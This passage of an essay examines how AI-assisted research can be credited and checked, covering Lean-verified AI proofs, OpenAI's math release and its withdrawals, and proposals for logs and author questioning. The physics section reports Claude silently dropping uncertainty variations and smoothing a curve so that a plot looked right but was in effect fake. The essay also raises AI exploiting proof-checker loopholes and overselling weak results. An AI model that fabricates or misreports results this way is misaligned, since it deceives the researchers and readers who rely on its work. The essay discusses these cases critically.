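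Yates (2026), a composer who was criticized for not declaring AI use in a physics paper, argues in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* that scientists should use the tools as much as they safely can, but that headlines should stop giving AI the credit. He adds that every disclosure naming ChatGPT or Claude is a free advertisement. That may be true, but readers need the model's name to check or repeat the work, and microscope makers get the same free publicity when papers name them.

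Radu and Rocher would expect Marta to go back and search the literature, since they hold researchers responsible for crediting ideas to their original authors, whatever tool produced the text. Gupta and Pruthi's audit supports this position, because the borrowed proposals often had one or two identifiable sources. The principle is harder to apply when a suggestion draws slightly on each of hundreds of papers, because nobody can cite them all. Scientists also don't cite everything that shaped their own thinking.

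Perhaps nobody owns the idea in such cases. Marta didn't think of it, no particular author did, and an LLM can't be an author under the usual rules. Other people may have received the same suggestion. When Gupta and Pruthi compared titles on the same topics, those written by LLMs were more alike than those written by people, with a spread about 24% smaller. If the model often suggests Marta's question, another student may already be counting moths to answer it.

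But "nobody" is a convenient answer for anyone who would rather not search, so it should come last. Cao is also mostly discussing credit for the finished result, while Radu and Rocher are mostly discussing credit for the idea. Marta can take credit for three years of work and still cite a 2015 paper in which someone had already asked her question, if she finds one. If she doesn't, she can write that the question came from an LLM and that she found no earlier source. A reader who recognises the idea will then know that she probably hadn't seen the original, and can tell her where it is.

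## Case studies: can the reasoning behind AI-assisted results be reconstructed?

Long before LLMs, most papers did not explain where their ideas came from. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because the standard format misrepresents how scientists think, not because they invent their facts. He said authors pretend that they gathered their results without any expectations and only considered what they might mean in the discussion section. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with a guess, and that this guess determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant.

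A reader in 1964 couldn't reconstruct the reasoning from a paper's text either, so it would be unfair to compare AI-assisted papers with an ideal paper that records every thought. But the 1964 reader could write to the author, who had made the choices and might remember them, much as Collins's laser builders phoned each other about electrodes. If an LLM made the choices, the author may never have known the reasons for them.

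### Three kinds of record

A result can leave behind three records, and a paper may have any of them without the others:

1. the justification, meaning the data, code or proof that a reader can check;
2. the history of choices, including the options that someone tried and rejected;
3. the explanation that the authors themselves can give when somebody asks.

Factoring a number shows the difference between the justification, history and explanation of a result. Suppose Marta finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The justification is the product itself, which anyone can check by multiplying. The history might be that she tried dividing by 3, 7, 11 and 13, gave up on that, and then noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7². The explanation is that a difference of two squares always splits into two factors, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which would also help her factor other numbers. If she had got the factors from a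 calculator, her answer would be just as correct, but she would have only the justification.

Medawar complained about how papers record the history of a result. LLMs could improve that record, because software can save every step. The explanation of the result is more at risk, since it exists only if a person has understood the work.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

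The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI can now do it in days, roughly as follows:

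1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language.
2. The AI writes the proof as code, in steps that the software can follow.
3. Lean checks that each step follows from what came before. If one doesn't, the code fails to compile.
4. If the code compiles, leaves no step unproved and adds no assumptions of its own, the statement is almost certainly true, even if no person has ever followed the argument.

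Checking that such code compiles answers only one of the four questions listed in Xena's post for readers to ask about it. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can make it accept a false proof, and sceptics expect AI systems to exploit any loophole they find.

People still have to understand the statement being proved. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version stated for all natural numbers looks right at first glance but is false. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may well have a proof.

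Similarly, in OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had it didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only the word "Lean" beside the title would wrongly assume that the code covered the conjecture itself.

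Checking the statement can be easy or very hard. For a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, the Lean statement is nine lines long. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the definitions alone took about 5,600 lines. Xena's post reports that, as of November, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

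Even compiling the code can be a problem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the same author's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A sign error and ten summaries

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI had warned in its notes that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues", according to the partial catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

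None of the three papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in Lean's favour, because the papers shared one error and so count as a single case, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code anyway. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that an argument that depended on a wrong sign would not have compiled in Lean.

There is much less information about how the results were found than about why they are correct. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only ten proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. They object to OpenAI's calling these summaries "reasoning traces". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* did give figures for computing time and for the number of problems attempted. The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000. Human mathematicians rarely publish their failure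 rate, so in this respect the release is more informative than an ordinary paper.

Losing the history matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a correct proof stays correct however someone found it. Medawar made the related point that discovery and proof can be the same act in deduction but are separate in experimental science. If Marta's script drops six gardens, a reader can't work out why from the final graph, whereas a mathematician with a complete proof has everything needed to work out, eventually, why the theorem is true.

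That work may take a long time, and it hadn't happened when OpenAI released the papers. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes the mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on the major results. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met that October, recommends giving people credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This would reward them for supplying the missing explanation, which mathematicians used to develop while finding the proof.

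### The physicist and the beautiful plot

Physics has no equivalent of Lean that can certify a whole paper, so a person has to check the work. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation in high-energy theory, at about the level of a second-year doctoral student. He gave instructions in text and never touched a file. The paper took two weeks, and he would normally have expected it to take a year.

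Schwartz asked Claude for a plot with a band showing how uncertain the prediction was. The standard method is to vary several ingredients of the calculation and see how far the curve moves. Claude decided that one set of variations was too large and dropped it. It then decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted it, which produced a plot that looked great but was in effect fake.

This is the same problem as Marta's with the six gardens, but this case is real and the supervisor noticed the error. A reader could not have detected it from the finished plot, because it lay in the choices behind the plot. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself. He concedes that he would have had to do the same for a new student's first project, but no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

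Schwartz could check the steps because he knew the standard method. He had also chosen a problem with an established theory and a clear goal, which makes mistakes easier to recognise. His paper has all three records because there were over 110 drafts and an expert had gone through the calculation. A beginner using the same model and prompts might have had only the drafts.

In a later essay, *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and how Claude linked it to more than a dozen other subjects, from population genetics to ecology. At first the links were often sound but not very interesting, a problem that checking every line of the calculations would not reveal. Schwartz therefore brought in experts to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

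Anthropic published both essays. That is a reason to be careful with the claim that two weeks replaced a year, but it makes the story of the plot more believable.

### Checking a write-up against a known answer

Schwartz caught the error because he was an expert. Another safeguard is to give an AI system a problem whose answer the testers already know. For example, they could ask a model to invent a method for training AI systems, then compare the result with a recent human method that the model hasn't seen. The testers would notice at once if the model's method achieved a tenth of the human method's gain but was written up as a breakthrough.

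A reader who had only the write-up would get a false impression, even if the underlying numbers were available. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer in advance, so a reader would have to go back to the experiments to find out.

For questions without a single right answer, the judges could be people who have done the same research but not yet published it. They might reject an agent's study even though all its code ran correctly, because it measured the wrong thing or its conclusions went too far. Even a complete log of the engineering might not show whether the study was good.

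### More than a notebook, and less read

The obvious remedy is to save everything. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a mathematicians' advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study proposed a version of this a week before OpenAI's release, drawing on more than 600 survey replies. The group asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also encourages them to release the model's first output unedited and to explain how they chose the problems. It would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use at all.

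OpenAI says it drew on this advice, but ten summaries for 372 problems is a modest start. Prompts show how much help the model got, which matters for credit, but their value is limited while the model is unreleased because nobody outside OpenAI can rerun them.

A full log can preserve far more than a laboratory notebook, including the dead ends that a tired student leaves out because they seem unimportant or embarrassing. If Medawar was right that papers misrepresent the thinking behind research, complete logs would be the first widely available record of how scientific work actually goes, or at least of the part that happens on a computer.

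The length of the record makes the reasoning hard to reconstruct. Schwartz's project used 36 million tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs read and write. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 45 weeks, roughly as long as the project saved Schwartz. Much of the text must be repetition, because a model rereads the same drafts and files many times, but even a tenth of it would take over a month to read.

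It seems better to have ordinary software record a few things that are hard to fake than to have an LLM summarise the log, because the summary would be another write-up that the reader has to trust. In Marta's case, the count of gardens after each step would be 40, 40, 34, and she would see the problem in seconds. For Schwartz's plot, the software could list the variations he requested beside those in the final band. However, somebody has to think of the right things to record beforehand.

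Anthropic's *Claude Science beta* advertises an app that "traces every step from data wrangling to publication", but this is the seller's description and gives no measure of how complete or usable the traces are. Even a perfect trace would show only that the script removed six gardens at a certain line. Judging whether it should have removed them requires knowledge of moths and street lamps.

Version histories are more modest, and they seem to work. OpenAI put its papers in a public repository with rules for revisions, and by 10 October it listed 14 repaired papers and the three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues consider that number of repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Anyone who had started building on one of the withdrawn papers could find out what had gone wrong. But a history that begins at publication leaves out the work before it, which Medawar wanted to see.

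### Asking the author

Questioning people can test whether they understand a result, which none of these remedies does. The dean at Chang'an University caught out a doctoral applicant with a single question. Mathematicians have long relied on seminars to test understanding, and Harvard CMSA insists that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces the authors' duty to understand a paper in detail. On their disclosure forms, journals ask authors which tool they used, which is a much easier question to answer.

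Questioning authors also has limits. For some of OpenAI's proofs, there may have been nobody to question at first. An hour's seminar on each of the 722 manuscripts would take 18 working weeks, not counting preparation. Authors also remember their work as more orderly than it was, so a fluent account of how they reached a result may be as misleading as the papers Medawar criticized.

A good examiner could avoid some of these problems without reading the whole log, by picking a few consequential steps from it at random and asking the author why each one is there and what would happen to the result without it. If the author can explain only 70% of such steps, five questions will expose at least one gap about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If she can explain 95%, she will answer all five about 77% of the time. Marta might not know beforehand that her script had dropped six gardens, but she would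 have a good reason to check if she knew that somebody might ask.
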